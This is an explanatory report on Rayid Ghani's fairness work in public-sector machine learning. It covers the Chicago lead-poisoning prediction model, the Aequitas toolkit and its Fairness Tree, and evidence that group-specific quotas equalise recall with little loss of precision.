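# Rayid Ghani's work on fair machine learning in public services and on government purchasing of AI

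## Ghani's programme and how a public-sector project is set up

Rayid Ghani is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who builds prediction systems with government agencies and non-profit organisations. The systems use machine learning, in which a statistical model learns from past records to estimate how likely an outcome is for a new person or place. A health department might use one to choose which homes to inspect for lead paint, and an education ministry to choose which pupils to offer extra help. Such agencies can seldom reach everyone who needs them, so the ranking of cases affects who goes without help. Much of Ghani's research concerns the fairness of that ranking. His group's main empirical claim is that, in the programmes it studied, it could remove large gaps between groups of people with no appreciable loss of accuracy. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani reported this result in *An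 Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021). In *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2023), Ghani advised a US Senate committee on how agencies should buy such systems.

### Career and the fellowship

Ghani completed a master's degree in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, according to the university's *AI Answers*. He directed analytics research at Accenture Labs, part of the consulting firm, and then served as chief scientist of Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, where he used data to reach and mobilise voters, donors and volunteers. At the University of Chicago, he started a summer fellowship, Data Science for Social Good (DSSG), in 2013, and founded and ran the Center for Data Science and Public Policy. He returned to Carnegie Mellon in the autumn of 2019 (Prastien, 2019, *Rayid Ghani, Pioneer in Applying AI to Social Issues,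 Joins Carnegie Mellon*). As of 2026, he is a Distinguished Career Professor there, jointly appointed in the Machine Learning Department and Heinz College, the university's school of information systems and public policy. He also leads the Data Science for Social Good Lab and co-leads the university's Responsible AI Initiative.

The fellowship is a full-time summer programme. Students of computing, statistics and the social sciences work in teams of three or four, under experienced mentors, on a problem that a government agency or non-profit brings. The 2022 session, the first after a pandemic break, had 24 fellows and six projects. DSSG's list of projects included distributing rental assistance in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to reduce homelessness, and routing calls for the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. Carnegie Mellon University's *Making Meaningful Impact Using Data Science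 for Social Good* describes another team, which helped Baltimore look for roof damage among 15,000 vacant homes. Kit Rodolfa, a colleague of Ghani's and co-author of the fairness studies, counted about 275 fellows in *Responsible AI to Benefit Society* (2022).

DSSG held no session in Pittsburgh in 2025, though it kept a year-round team at Carnegie Mellon. The 2026 fellowship took place at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. It lasted ten weeks instead of the usual twelve and was open only to graduate students already at US universities.

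### The goal and the action

Before any modelling, the group "scopes" a project by turning an agency's broad problem into one that analysis can help with. DSSG's *Scoping Data (for Social Good) Projects*, a guide from the Chicago years that draws on more than 100 projects, has four steps. The team defines the goal, lists the actions the agency can take, finds the data and chooses the analysis, considering privacy, transparency, equity and accountability along the way. The guide puts data third because, in the group's experience, teams that start from the data often produce analysis that nobody can act on.

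Its work on childhood lead poisoning in Chicago shows how much the first step can change a project. Lead, mostly from old paint, does children permanent harm. The city's health department could not force an owner to remove it until a child living in the home had tested positive, when the child had already absorbed it. The department also could not inspect every building in advance. Potash, Brew and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive Modeling for Public Health*, estimated that inspecting the city's 197,157 older buildings would take 76 years and $98 million at current staffing.

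The department first wanted more effective inspections. One way to achieve this is to rank buildings by how likely they are to contain lead and inspect the likeliest first, but this can send inspectors to homes where no child will ever live. The goal therefore became finding hazards in homes with a child at risk. It was later revised again, to identifying the children at highest risk of future poisoning and acting on their homes, which requires ranking children rather than buildings.

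Other agencies face choices that analysts can't settle for them, and DSSG leaves these to policymakers. A school district that wants more pupils to graduate could focus on those only slightly at risk, who are probably easier to influence, or on those least likely to finish, who need far more help. Environmental inspectors often ask for a higher hit rate, the share of visits that turn up a violation, when their goal is fewer violations overall, and the two may require different inspection lists.

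The second step is to tie the goal to actions that staff can take. On DSSG's *Data Science Project Scoping Worksheet*, agencies fill in who carries out each action, on whom, how often and through what channel. The programme's capacity then determines k, the most cases it can take on. The Chicago department was considering between 500 and 5,000 children a year, roughly the top 1% to 10% of those the model scored. In top-k selection, the model gives each child a risk score, staff sort the list by score, and the programme works through the first k names. Lamba and colleagues used this method on all four of their problems, with k between 500 and 10,000. Only the order of the names matters, so a score of 0.3 need not mean a 30% chance of poisoning.

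### The data and the label

The data have to match the action in detail and timing, so a programme that visits individual homes needs records about individual homes. *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?* (2025) ranks 136 neighbourhoods in Chicago, New York and Washington by lead prevalence, the share of children without a test and reliance on public health insurance. This ranking may be enough to decide where to run a testing drive, but an inspector cannot use it to choose individual homes. In Chicago, the worst areas alone held more houses than the city could inspect, and Potash and colleagues found that predictions improved greatly once they added the history of each address.

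The city gave the team the results of 2.5 million blood tests from 1993 to 2013, covering about a million children, and 120,000 home-inspection records. The team added building age and condition, property values and census figures. Much of the work was in linking these datasets, because about 12% of the blood-test records had errors in the name or date of birth, and only a fifth of the addresses matched the city's list before cleaning. According to a Chicago official in *Getting Ahead of Lead* (2019), NCHH's notes of a webinar, past agreements gave no authority to use certain variables in statistical models, so the department's attorney helped to amend the health commissioner's powers to cover data science.

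Next the team needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Lamba and colleagues describe choosing it with the partner agency, usually as an event within a fixed period after the prediction, such as a jail booking in the next 12 months. For lead poisoning, the label is a blood lead test above a threshold, and choosing the threshold took some judgement. The 2015 model used the federal reference level of 5 micrograms per decilitre. A follow-up study raised the threshold to 6, because until 2016 some laboratories could not measure levels below 5.

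The label also exists only for children who were tested. An earlier survey of two of Chicago's riskiest neighbourhoods had found that 61% of the children had never had a test. A model can learn nothing directly about untested children.

### Whether prediction is needed

As well as prediction, the guide covers description, detection, optimisation and behaviour change. An election campaign, for example, can predict which of its supporters are unlikely to vote, but it has to run experiments to learn what would get them to the polls. Ghani told the senators that organisations too often set out to buy "AI" without asking whether it should be part of the solution.

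Where the question does call for a risk score, a team can compare the model with a simpler rule or with what the agency already does. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that a public-sector model has to beat current practice but shouldn't be expected to be perfect. They draw on years of work in the DSSG programme and thank Ghani for the setting that shaped their ideas. They are therefore defending a practice they took part in, but their standard is still useful because a model can fail to meet it.

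### Testing on later years

The group tests its models the way an agency will use them, which is to predict future outcomes. The analyst picks a cut-off date, trains the model only on information available before it, and checks the predictions against what happened afterwards. The usual textbook method holds back a random portion of the records for testing, which lets a model use records from 2013 to "predict" outcomes in 2011.

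Shuffling the data makes a model look better than it is in two ways. The first is leakage, where the model uses information from after the moment of prediction. In the 2015 study, the strongest predictor of a positive result was the child's age on the day of the test, but a department scoring an infant does not know when that test will happen. The team had to substitute an estimate based on the child's age at the cut-off and the average age at testing. Second, conditions change between training and use, and a shuffled test hides this by giving the model examples from every period.

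Even with a cut-off date, a model in use changes the records used to train its successor, as De Unánue and Sobrino point out. Suppose an inspection prevents lead poisoning in a high-risk child in Chicago. The database then shows a child with a high risk score and a clean blood test, and the next model may rate similar children as low-risk.

Potash, Ghani and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning*, set the cut-off at 1 January 2014. They trained an updated model on 194,786 children born from 2007 to 2012 and tested it on 6,812 children born in 2013, all enrolled in WIC, a nutrition programme for low-income families. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, using more than 1,000 predictors. They compared it with a short regression formula, adapted from one already in use in North Carolina, with housing age,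 income, racial composition and neighbourhood as inputs.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

By the end of 2018, 5,549 of the 6,812 children had a blood test on record, and 271 had shown elevated lead. The base rate, meaning the share of tested children with elevated lead, was therefore 4.9%. Precision is the share of children on the list who turned out to have elevated lead. Recall is the share of all children with elevated lead who were on the list.

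| Share of children selected | Precision, random forest | Precision, regression | Recall, random forest | Recall, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 15.5% | 7.8% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Top 20% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 42.4% | 38.4% |

The random forest's percentages mean that its top 5% included about 44 of the 271 children whose tests showed elevated lead. The regression found about 22, and a random draw of the same size would have found 14. About 240 children on the random forest's list were false positives, whose tests never showed elevated lead. The list missed about 227 children who did have elevated lead, the false negatives. A perfect ranking would have caught nearly all 271, so these records leave much about lead poisoning unpredicted.

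Whether machine learning was worth the extra effort depends on k, the share of children the city could reach. At one child in twenty, it doubled the yield of the short formula. At one in five, the difference between the two models could be due to chance, so a department with that much capacity could reasonably use the formula.

The two measures are closely related. If N is the number of children, then

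recall = precision × k ÷ (N × base rate).

For a given population and k, the model with higher precision therefore also has higher recall, so an analyst can compare models on either measure. When comparing two groups, however, the one with higher precision may not have higher recall, because the groups can differ in base rate and in their share of the list.

A lower base rate can also reduce precision, which could easily mislead a manager. The share of tested children with elevated lead fell from 8.5% in the 2010 birth cohort to 4.9% in the 2013 cohort, and precision in the top 5% fell from 22.5% to about 15%. Recall held steady or rose. The model was ranking children as well as before, but there were fewer children with elevated lead to find.

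How many false positives to accept for each child found depends on the harm each kind of error does. Here a false positive mostly means an unnecessary offer of an inspection, which can still lead to harm, though it seems minor next to a poisoned child. Remediation can throw lead dust into the air, and the 2015 study found that blood lead rose by at least 5 micrograms after remediation in 9.3% of its sample. The 2020 study also mentions illegal retaliation by landlords.

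### The Chicago pilot

From October 2016 to September 2017, the department tried out the list. It offered free inspections, by letter and then by phone, to WIC families with high-risk babies under a year old. Fewer than 6% of the 478 offers led to an inspection (27 in total). When the department offered inspections after a positive test, 58% of families accepted.

Inspectors found lead-paint hazards in 20 of the 27 homes, or 74%. Potash and colleagues estimated from the age of the housing that 57% of homes in the study population had such hazards, and inspections that followed a positive test found them 84% of the time. The pilot's rate falls between these two, as one would hope, but 27 homes are too few to establish that ordering. Finding hazards is also a step short of the goal set during scoping. The pilot did not measure whether any child's blood lead was lower as a result, and evidence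 from elsewhere is discouraging. A randomised trial of home treatment in Cincinnati found no significant reduction overall, though it found one among Black children, who were at higher risk. That gives some reason to aim such work at the riskiest homes, but it does not show that Chicago's inspections worked.

The model worked, but the programme around it reached very few families. The group's current rules for choosing projects are strict about how a model's output will be used. According to DSSG's *What Makes a Strong Data Science for Social Good Project Partner?* (2026), the group considers hundreds of potential projects a year and looks for a partner that is responsible for the decision in question, and for a plan that covers who will use the output and how to measure its effect. It calls the partner the strongest predictor of success, based on experience, but gives no figures. *The Hardness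 of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), which draws on interviews, similarly lists organisation, communication and collaboration among the main barriers to deployment.

Scoping is slow, and few people know both the methods and the field. In *Towards Automated Scoping of AI for Social Good Projects*, Emmerson, Ghani and Shi (2025) built an agent that uses a large language model to draft project proposals from the scientific literature. In a blind review, its drafts were comparable to those of experts. The agent could save weeks of reading. But the Chicago team's hardest problem was getting families to accept an inspection, and it isn't clear that a better-written proposal would have helped with that.

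## Choosing a fairness measure and auditing a model with Aequitas

A model that finds twice as many cases as a simple formula may still find most of them in one group of people. To check, an analyst can compute precision and recall separately for each protected group, such as one defined by race, income or age. There are several other measures, and they often give conflicting results for the same model. Ghani's group built Aequitas, a free, open-source toolkit, to compute these measures and help agencies choose one. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) describe the toolkit in *Aequitas*. They released it from the University of Chicago in May 2018.

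### Why fairness measures conflict

The standard example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to guide decisions such as setting bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published two years of COMPAS predictions from Broward County, Florida, and *Bias and Fairness*, a worked example for Aequitas users, audits them. COMPAS looks unfair by false positive rate, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flags. Among people with no new arrest within two years, it had rated 44.8% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23.4% of white defendants. It looks fair by precision, because a flag was about equally reliable in both groups. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who had no new arrest, was 0.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

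Much of this is arithmetic. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p. Then pN people have the outcome, and the model correctly flags recall × pN of them. For each correct flag it makes (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−precision)/precision] × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives. With precision at 60% and recall at 36%, a group with a base rate of 20% has a false positive rate of 6%, and a group with a base rate of 40% has a false positive rate of 16%. In the COMPAS records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. That difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black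 defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Differences in precision and recall raise the ratio to the observed 1.9.

The formula takes the base rates as given. An agency can't use it to determine which gap does the most harm, because that depends on what the agency does to the people it selects.

### The Fairness Tree

Before the release, Saleiro and colleagues had data scientists and policymakers try the toolkit on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on which one suited their problem. The researchers then worked with policymakers to design the Fairness Tree, a diagram that helps users choose a measure based on their policy choices. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues later revised the tree while working with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office (*Case Study*, 2020).

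An agency first decides whether it cares about who the model selects or about the model's mistakes. If it cares about who is selected, it then chooses between equal numbers from each group and numbers in proportion to each group's size. Checking either one requires no outcome data.

If mistakes matter, the agency next considers whether its action is punitive or assistive. When the action is punitive, mistakes harm people who did not warrant it, so the agency looks at false positives. When it is assistive, mistakes harm people who needed help and did not get it, so the agency looks at false negatives. The agency then chooses the denominator of the error rate, based on whose chances of a mistake it wants to equalise.

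| Type of action | People the agency is concerned about | Measure to compare across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive | Everyone in the group | False positives ÷ group size |
| Punitive | Those it acts against | False discovery rate |
| Punitive | Those who did not warrant action | False positive rate |
| Assistive, places for many | Everyone in the group | False negatives ÷ group size |
| Assistive, places for many | Those it leaves out | False omission rate: the share of them in need |
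| Assistive, places for many | Those in need | False negative rate: the share of them it misses |
| Assistive, few places | Those in need | Recall |

The last row covers most of the programmes Ghani's group works with, and the Los Angeles project shows why it is separate. The office wanted to prepare social-service plans in advance for the 150 people most likely to return to the criminal justice system. It had records of 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or jail booking, of whom 18,374 (4.42%) returned within six months. Of the 150 people on the model's list, 109 returned. The false omission rate, which is the share of people left off the list who returned, was 4.40%, and even a perfect list would have lowered it only to 4.39%. Because this rate is almost the same as the base rate, comparing it between groups amounts to comparing their base rates, and we learn almost nothing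 about the model.

The false negative rate is hard to compare across groups when a programme can reach under 1% of those in need, because every group's rate is above 99% and the ratio between any two is close to 1. Recall, which is one minus the false negative rate, makes the gap easier to see, since recall of 1% for one group is twice the 0.5% for another. Rodolfa and colleagues also point out that equal recall means the people served reflect how need is spread across groups, which a programme can aim for even when it can't serve everyone in need.

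This reversed the group's earlier advice. In the 2018 paper, the group audited what is evidently the same project, with the city's name removed, and chose the false omission rate as its measure. It reported rates of 5.6% for Black people, 4.4% for Hispanic people and 3.5% for white people, and treated the gaps as bias in the model. By the 2020 argument, those gaps mostly reflect differences in base rates. When Rodolfa and colleagues measured recall instead, Black and white people fared about the same and Hispanic people were clearly under-represented, so the group that seemed worst off changed with the measure.

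The tree also treats every action as either punitive or assistive, but some are both. Saleiro and colleagues cite housing inspections that lead to fines as an example of punitive action. In Chicago's lead programme, an inspection offered help to the family but could still cost the landlord money. The group chose to check both kinds of error in a project to identify police officers at risk of misconduct or other harmful incidents, where the department would respond with training or counselling.

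### An audit, step by step

A hypothetical support programme has 150 places. Group A has 1,000 people, 200 of them in need, and group B has 500 people, 100 of them in need. The model selects 120 people from A, 72 of them in need, and 30 from B, 18 of them in need.

The analyst starts with a table that has one row per person and columns for the score or decision, the actual outcome, and at least one attribute such as race or sex. Without the outcome column, Aequitas can report only who was selected. The rows should cover everyone the programme considered, and the predictions must be for data the model did not train on.

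The analyst next chooses a reference group, and the toolkit compares every other group with it. The default is the largest group, which is A in this example. The analyst can also name a group, or use whichever has the lowest value on each measure. The choice hardly matters with two groups, but with three it can change the result. If the three groups have recall of 30%, 36% and 44%, all are within tolerance of the middle group, but the lowest is far outside tolerance of the highest.

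The toolkit then counts correct and incorrect decisions in each group, computes the measures, and divides each group's value by the reference group's to get the disparity. Finally, it checks whether each disparity falls within a tolerance band. Ghani, Saleiro and Hinkson (2018), in *Source code for src.aequitas.fairness*, set the default threshold at 0.8, so a disparity passes if it lies between 0.8 and 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8).

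| Measure | Group A | Group B | Disparity (B ÷ A) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | Pass |
| Recall | 36% | 18% | 0.50 | Fail |
| False negative rate | 64% | 82% | 1.28 | Fail |
| False omission rate | 14.5% | 17.4% | 1.20 | Pass |
| False positive rate | 6% | 3% | 0.50 | Fail |
| Share of group selected | 12% | 6% | 0.50 | Fail |

A manager who looked only at precision would see no problem, since in both groups three in five places go to someone in need. But a person in need in group A is twice as likely to get a place as one in group B. Both groups have the same base rate, 20%, so the gap arises because the model puts too few people from B on the list.

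The false negative rate fails only narrowly, although it covers the same people as recall. If the programme had a tenth as many places and selected people in the same pattern, recall would still fail at 0.50, but the false negative rate would pass easily at 1.02.

The final report gives an overall verdict, the groups that failed, and tables of the measures and disparities. According to Aequitas' *Understanding Output*, the verdict is "fair" only if every measure passes. A model tested on all of them will probably fail, so the verdict is useful only if the agency has chosen its measure beforehand. One measure requires the programme to select equal numbers from each group, so a group half the size of the reference group fails it even when selection is exactly proportional. When base rates differ, further failures are likely because of the formula above.

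### The toolkit's first case studies

Saleiro and colleagues audited three projects and concluded that the models were often biased, but that agencies' existing methods were usually much more biased. The paper's evidence does not fully support this conclusion, which would otherwise be a strong argument for audited models.

In the criminal justice project, the model's precision was 73%, compared with 43% for the city's existing rule, which ranked people by how often they had recently been in the system. The paper reports that the old rule was more biased on both false omission and false discovery rates, but doesn't give the figures. The comparison of false omission rates is weak evidence, because any two lists of 150 from 400,000 people have almost the same false omission rates.

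The second project predicted which of about 1,600 patients at an HIV clinic would drop out of care, so that staff could offer help to the 10% at highest risk. The paper compares the model with rules based on clinicians' judgement. The model's false omission rate for white patients was 1.19 times that for African Americans, which is within the band, compared with 1.39 times under the rules. The model also missed fewer men and fewer women than the rules did, but the rate for men was 1.56 times that for women under both methods, so the disparity between the sexes, which Aequitas defines as this ratio, did not change.

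The third was the police project, which a department put into use in November 2017. The model flagged 10–15% more of the high-risk officers than the old system and cut the false positive rate by 40%, but it was less reliable for divorced officers and, to a lesser extent, African American officers. The paper does not compare these gaps with the old system's. It gives the same figures for the racial and age make-up of the police list as for the criminal justice project, apparently because of a copying error.

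### Aequitas Flow and the current version

The original toolkit could detect a disparity but not correct one. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) added 15 methods, including ordinary models for comparison. Some change the training data, for example by resampling it so that groups have equal base rates. Others build a fairness constraint into training or adjust the results afterwards with group-specific thresholds. The software trains many models, plots each by performance and fairness, and highlights the one with the best trade-off. How to weigh performance against fairness is a policy choice, so an agency should not leave it to the software.

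Most of the developers of this release work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and Ghani is a co-author. They compare it with two better-known toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, and find that neither offers a complete pipeline for such experiments. But Aequitas Flow handles only yes-or-no outcomes, while the other two also handle predictions of quantities.

Snyk's software-security listing gives 30 January 2024 as the release date of Aequitas 1.0.0, which contains Aequitas Flow. In May 2026 it was still the latest version on the Python package index. The project has not been abandoned, since Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded a change to the code on 16 January 2026, along with 59 open issues. An earlier count found about 24,000 downloads a month, but many downloads are automatic and possibly few lead to an audit.

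### What an audit cannot show

The most serious limit of an audit is that it relies on the recorded outcome (the label) being true, so it can't detect bias in the records themselves. If 200 people in group B are in need but officials have recorded only 100 of them, the audit still gives a recall of 18%. The true figure is between 9% and 15%, depending on how many of the 12 apparent false positives were really in need.

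Arrest records are a well-known case of this bias, because heavier policing of a neighbourhood produces more arrests for the same behaviour. Rodolfa and colleagues accept this but give two reasons for using the records in Los Angeles. The programme helps the people it selects, and its plans take effect only if a person comes back into the system, so it needs to predict returns. This reasoning holds for the programme but would not hold if another agency used the same scores to decide on bail, a misuse they acknowledge is possible.

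An audit also requires data on which group each person belongs to. In Los Angeles, people whose race or ethnicity was unknown were under-represented on the list, and no one can say which communities they came from. The toolkit checks one attribute at a time, so a gap affecting young Hispanic women, for example, may not appear unless the analyst creates a column for that combination.

Small groups are also hard to audit. The COMPAS records cover more than 7,000 people, but only 32 are Asian and 18 Native American. According to the toolkit's worked example, results for such groups are unreliable, and users can hide them in charts. The pass-or-fail test does not account for chance. There can be few people to compare even when the population is large. Only about 15 of the 150 people on the 2018 Los Angeles list were white, so a change of two or three correct predictions could change whether a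 disparity passes the test.

The 0.8 threshold has little justification. It comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment law, under which regulators look more closely at an employer if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to Californian guidance from 1972. They found no official reason for the number, only a recollection that it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Federal guidance described the rule as a rule of thumb and "not intended as a legal definition", and courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

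Watkins and Chen criticise Aequitas in particular for applying the band to error rates as well as selection rates. Their objection is sound, because false positive rates of 50% and 41% pass while rates of 2% and 1% fail, although the first gap affects far more people. An agency could choose its own threshold, but users tend to keep the default. Fairlearn doesn't suggest a threshold, and its *Common fairness metrics* page warns of a very common misuse of the rule. But Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, did not find one and took 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

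A model can also pass the audit without making anyone better off. In the invented example, the agency could equalise recall by dropping people from group A until only 36 of its 200 in need had a place. The model would then pass on recall, but 36 fewer people in need would get help and no one in group B would gain anything. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. Equal recall is a sensible goal for a programme with limited places, but an agency should check the number of people it helps in each group as well as the recall ratio.

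There is little research on how people use these toolkits, and less on Aequitas. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) studied only users of Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The main evidence on Aequitas is feedback that its developers collected themselves, which led to the Fairness Tree. Ghani has not replied directly to Watkins and Chen, but he has made a related criticism of the field. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, which he co-wrote with Black, Naidu and colleagues, objects that work on bias often consists of enforcing an arbitrarily chosen measure. It calls on developers to examine every choice made in building a model, including the choice of data and label, which an audit of the finished predictions cannot assess.

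## Correcting unequal selection and measuring the cost in accuracy

When an audit shows that a programme reaches a smaller share of the people in need in one group than in another, the agency can keep the model and change how many places each group gets. Ghani's team does this by setting a separate score threshold for each group, so that people in the under-served group can get a place with a lower score. The method adapts a 2016 proposal by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues to programmes with a fixed number of places. The loss in accuracy depends on whom the programme drops and whom it adds.

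### Setting the quotas

The analyst starts with an earlier cohort whose outcomes the agency already knows. The analyst ranks each group's members from highest to lowest score and records beside each name the share of the group's people in need found up to that point. The analyst then merges the lists, orders everyone by this share (the within-group recall) instead of by score, and takes the first k names. The number of those names that come from each group becomes that group's quota. For the next cohort, whose outcomes are still unknown, staff fill each quota with the group's highest-scoring people.

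Recall never falls as a list gets longer, so apart from ties only one set of quotas equalises recall for a given k. Ghani's group carries forward the quotas rather than the score cut-offs because scores drift over time, and fixed cut-offs could then select more people than the programme can serve.

In the hypothetical programme from the audit, recall was 36% in group A and 18% in group B. Suppose that in each group, 60% of the people who would lose or gain a place are in need. Moving 20 places from A to B takes help from 12 people in need in A and gives it to 12 in B. Recall becomes 30% in both groups and precision stays at 60%.

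Now suppose only 30% of the people the model adds in B are in need. The agency then has to move 30 places from A to B to equalize recall. Eighteen people in need in A lose their places and nine in B gain one, which leaves recall at 27% in each group and precision at 54%.

Two formulas give both results. Let a be the share in need among the people who lose places in A, and b the share among those who gain them in B. If A has n people in need and B has m, then

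places moved = (recall in A − recall in B) ÷ (a/n + b/m)

loss of precision = places moved × (a − b) ÷ k

The loss is zero when a equals b. An agency with a single cut-off starts near that point, provided a given score means the same risk in both groups, because the last person selected and the first person left out then have about the same chance of being in need. The first swaps therefore cause almost no loss, but the loss per swap grows as the agency goes further down B's list and further up A's.

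### The options in Los Angeles

Rodolfa and colleagues worked out quotas for the Los Angeles City Attorney's list of 150 people, on which Hispanic people were under-represented. They gave officials the choice of correcting the imbalance within the 150 places or expanding the programme to 218 or 228. Keeping 150 places would reduce precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correct selections to 106. Expanding would let the office add people from under-served groups without dropping anyone, but it would have to prepare about 50% more plans.

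In his October 2022 slides, *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?*, Ghani called this a "policy menu". The options are efficiency, equality and equity, and the slides put the extra cost of equality and of equity at 2% each. Equality and equity differ because equal recall does not narrow existing gaps. If the service worked equally well for everyone, equal recall would cut returns to the justice system by the same proportion in every group and leave the ratio between the groups' rates unchanged. To reduce that ratio, the office would have to aim for higher recall in the groups with higher base rates, which is presumably what the slides mean by equity.

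Three people out of 150 is a small cost, and small enough that another six months of data could have erased or doubled it.

### Four more programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested the method on four other problems. Three came from projects with governments. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies, and was based on a hypothetical programme to help requests likely to fall short of their funding goals.

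| Setting | Predicted outcome | k | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within 12 months | 500 | 12% | White and non-white people |
| San Jose, California | Housing violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | Pupil not returning next year | 10,000 | 25% | Pupils much older than their classmates, and others |
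| DonorsChoose | Request not fully funded within 4 months | 1,000 | 24% | Schools with more and less poverty |

Places were scarce in all four settings. El Salvador had about 300,000 pupils in each yearly cohort, and 25% of them left school, so there were roughly 75,000 leavers for 10,000 places.

Every problem showed a gap in recall before correction. Rodolfa and colleagues reported gaps ranging from 50% in Johnson County, in favour of white people, to as much as 250% in El Salvador. Lamba and colleagues, working on the same four problems, reported gaps of 30% to 100%.

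With the quotas in place, the gaps shrank sharply and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting. One point is five people on a list of 500, or 100 pupils on El Salvador's list. The p-values for the differences in precision ranged from 0.47 in San Jose to 0.84 in Johnson County, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The researchers examined Johnson County most closely. In one test period they applied quotas to every model they had trained, and precision fell by 0.06 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Across test periods, the uncorrected models' recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the quotas made recall nearly equal. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, were more erratic. The researchers also tried longer and shorter lists, and resampled the data so that Hispanic people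 made up from 5% to 38% of the population. The quotas did not appreciably reduce accuracy in either case.

Carnegie Mellon announced the result in October 2021 in Aupperlee's *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate* (2021). "You actually can get both," Ghani said in the announcement, but he added that off-the-shelf systems would not achieve this.

### Why the other corrections failed

Lamba and colleagues tried several ways to fix the model itself, which might appeal to an agency uneasy about quotas. None worked reliably on the four problems.

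The simplest method is to remove the protected attribute from the data. This narrowed the gap somewhat in DonorsChoose and El Salvador, but moderately reduced precision in El Salvador. It had no effect in San Jose and made the Johnson County models slightly less fair. Other records often contain much the same information as the attribute, and a model given the attribute can sometimes predict better for the smaller group.

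The researchers tried six ways of resampling the training data. Several helped in DonorsChoose and El Salvador, but none produced fair results in San Jose or Johnson County. One led the DonorsChoose model to select no projects from the protected group. An agency could not have known in advance which one to use.

Lamba and colleagues also tried a method that builds a fairness constraint into training. It helped slightly in three settings and made the gap worse in El Salvador. The constraint equalises errors around the model's own yes-or-no threshold, but a programme with k places selects only the k highest scores, which puts the cutoff much higher, where the constraint no longer holds. Because of this mismatch, which they acknowledge, we can conclude little from these results about how such methods perform when places are unlimited.

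Finally, an agency can train many models and pick a fair one. In DonorsChoose this closed the gap but reduced precision by nearly half. In Johnson County a ratio of 1.27 remained even after a large loss of precision, and in San Jose the gap didn't shrink at all. Someone who had tried only this method would have concluded that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy.

Group-specific thresholds worked in all four settings. Choosing a separate model for each group worked about as well when combined with the same quotas, but did not improve precision. In San Jose, where the data covered fewer than 5,000 properties, training each of those models only on its own group's records lowered precision and reversed the gap.

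Cruz and Hardt (2023) came to a similar view of the method in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained more than 11,000 models on six datasets and found that adjusting the most accurate model afterwards could match the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates. Hardt helped devise the original method, so he has some stake in it, but the experiments are separate from Ghani's. The results support using thresholds, but they don't show that this can be done without losing accuracy.

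### How far the result extends

A high p-value means only that the test found no significant difference in accuracy between the corrected and uncorrected lists, not that they are equally accurate. El Salvador had only five test cohorts, and precision varies from year to year, so the test could have missed a modest real loss. An equivalence test would have addressed the claim directly by checking whether the data rule out a loss larger than some agreed size. The observed differences are better evidence than the p-values, because they are small enough that most agencies would accept them. But "negligible" describes them more accurately than the announcement's statement that gaps could disappear "without a loss of accuracy".

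Rodolfa and colleagues would expect a larger loss of accuracy under two conditions. The first is that the agency has many places to fill. Near the top of a ranking, people in need are common on both sides of the cut-off, so a few swaps close the gap. Further down they are sparser, and the agency has to reassign more places to find them. The second is that the model predicts much less well for one group, as in the second case of the worked example.

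In *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), Goethals, Delaney and colleagues tested the claim on six benchmark datasets, with lists covering from 1% to 100% of the population. Equalising recall lowered precision by between 0 and 1.4 points, averaged over all list lengths. That is close to what Ghani's group found, but the loss varied a lot with list length. In four of the six datasets it was largest for short lists, although scarcity is supposed to make it smaller. A few bad swaps can take up a large part of a short list, even though they hardly affect accuracy across a whole population.

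Goethals and colleagues therefore agree only in part. They found the loss of accuracy negligible on short lists when the model was good and the base rate was much higher than the share of people selected. The group's programmes mostly fit that description. The El Salvador programme selected about 3% of pupils, with a base rate of 25%, and the San Jose programme selected about 11% of properties, with a base rate of 43%. Chicago's lead programme might not fit, because its longest lists would cover a larger share of children than the share with elevated lead, so equal recall might reduce accuracy there.

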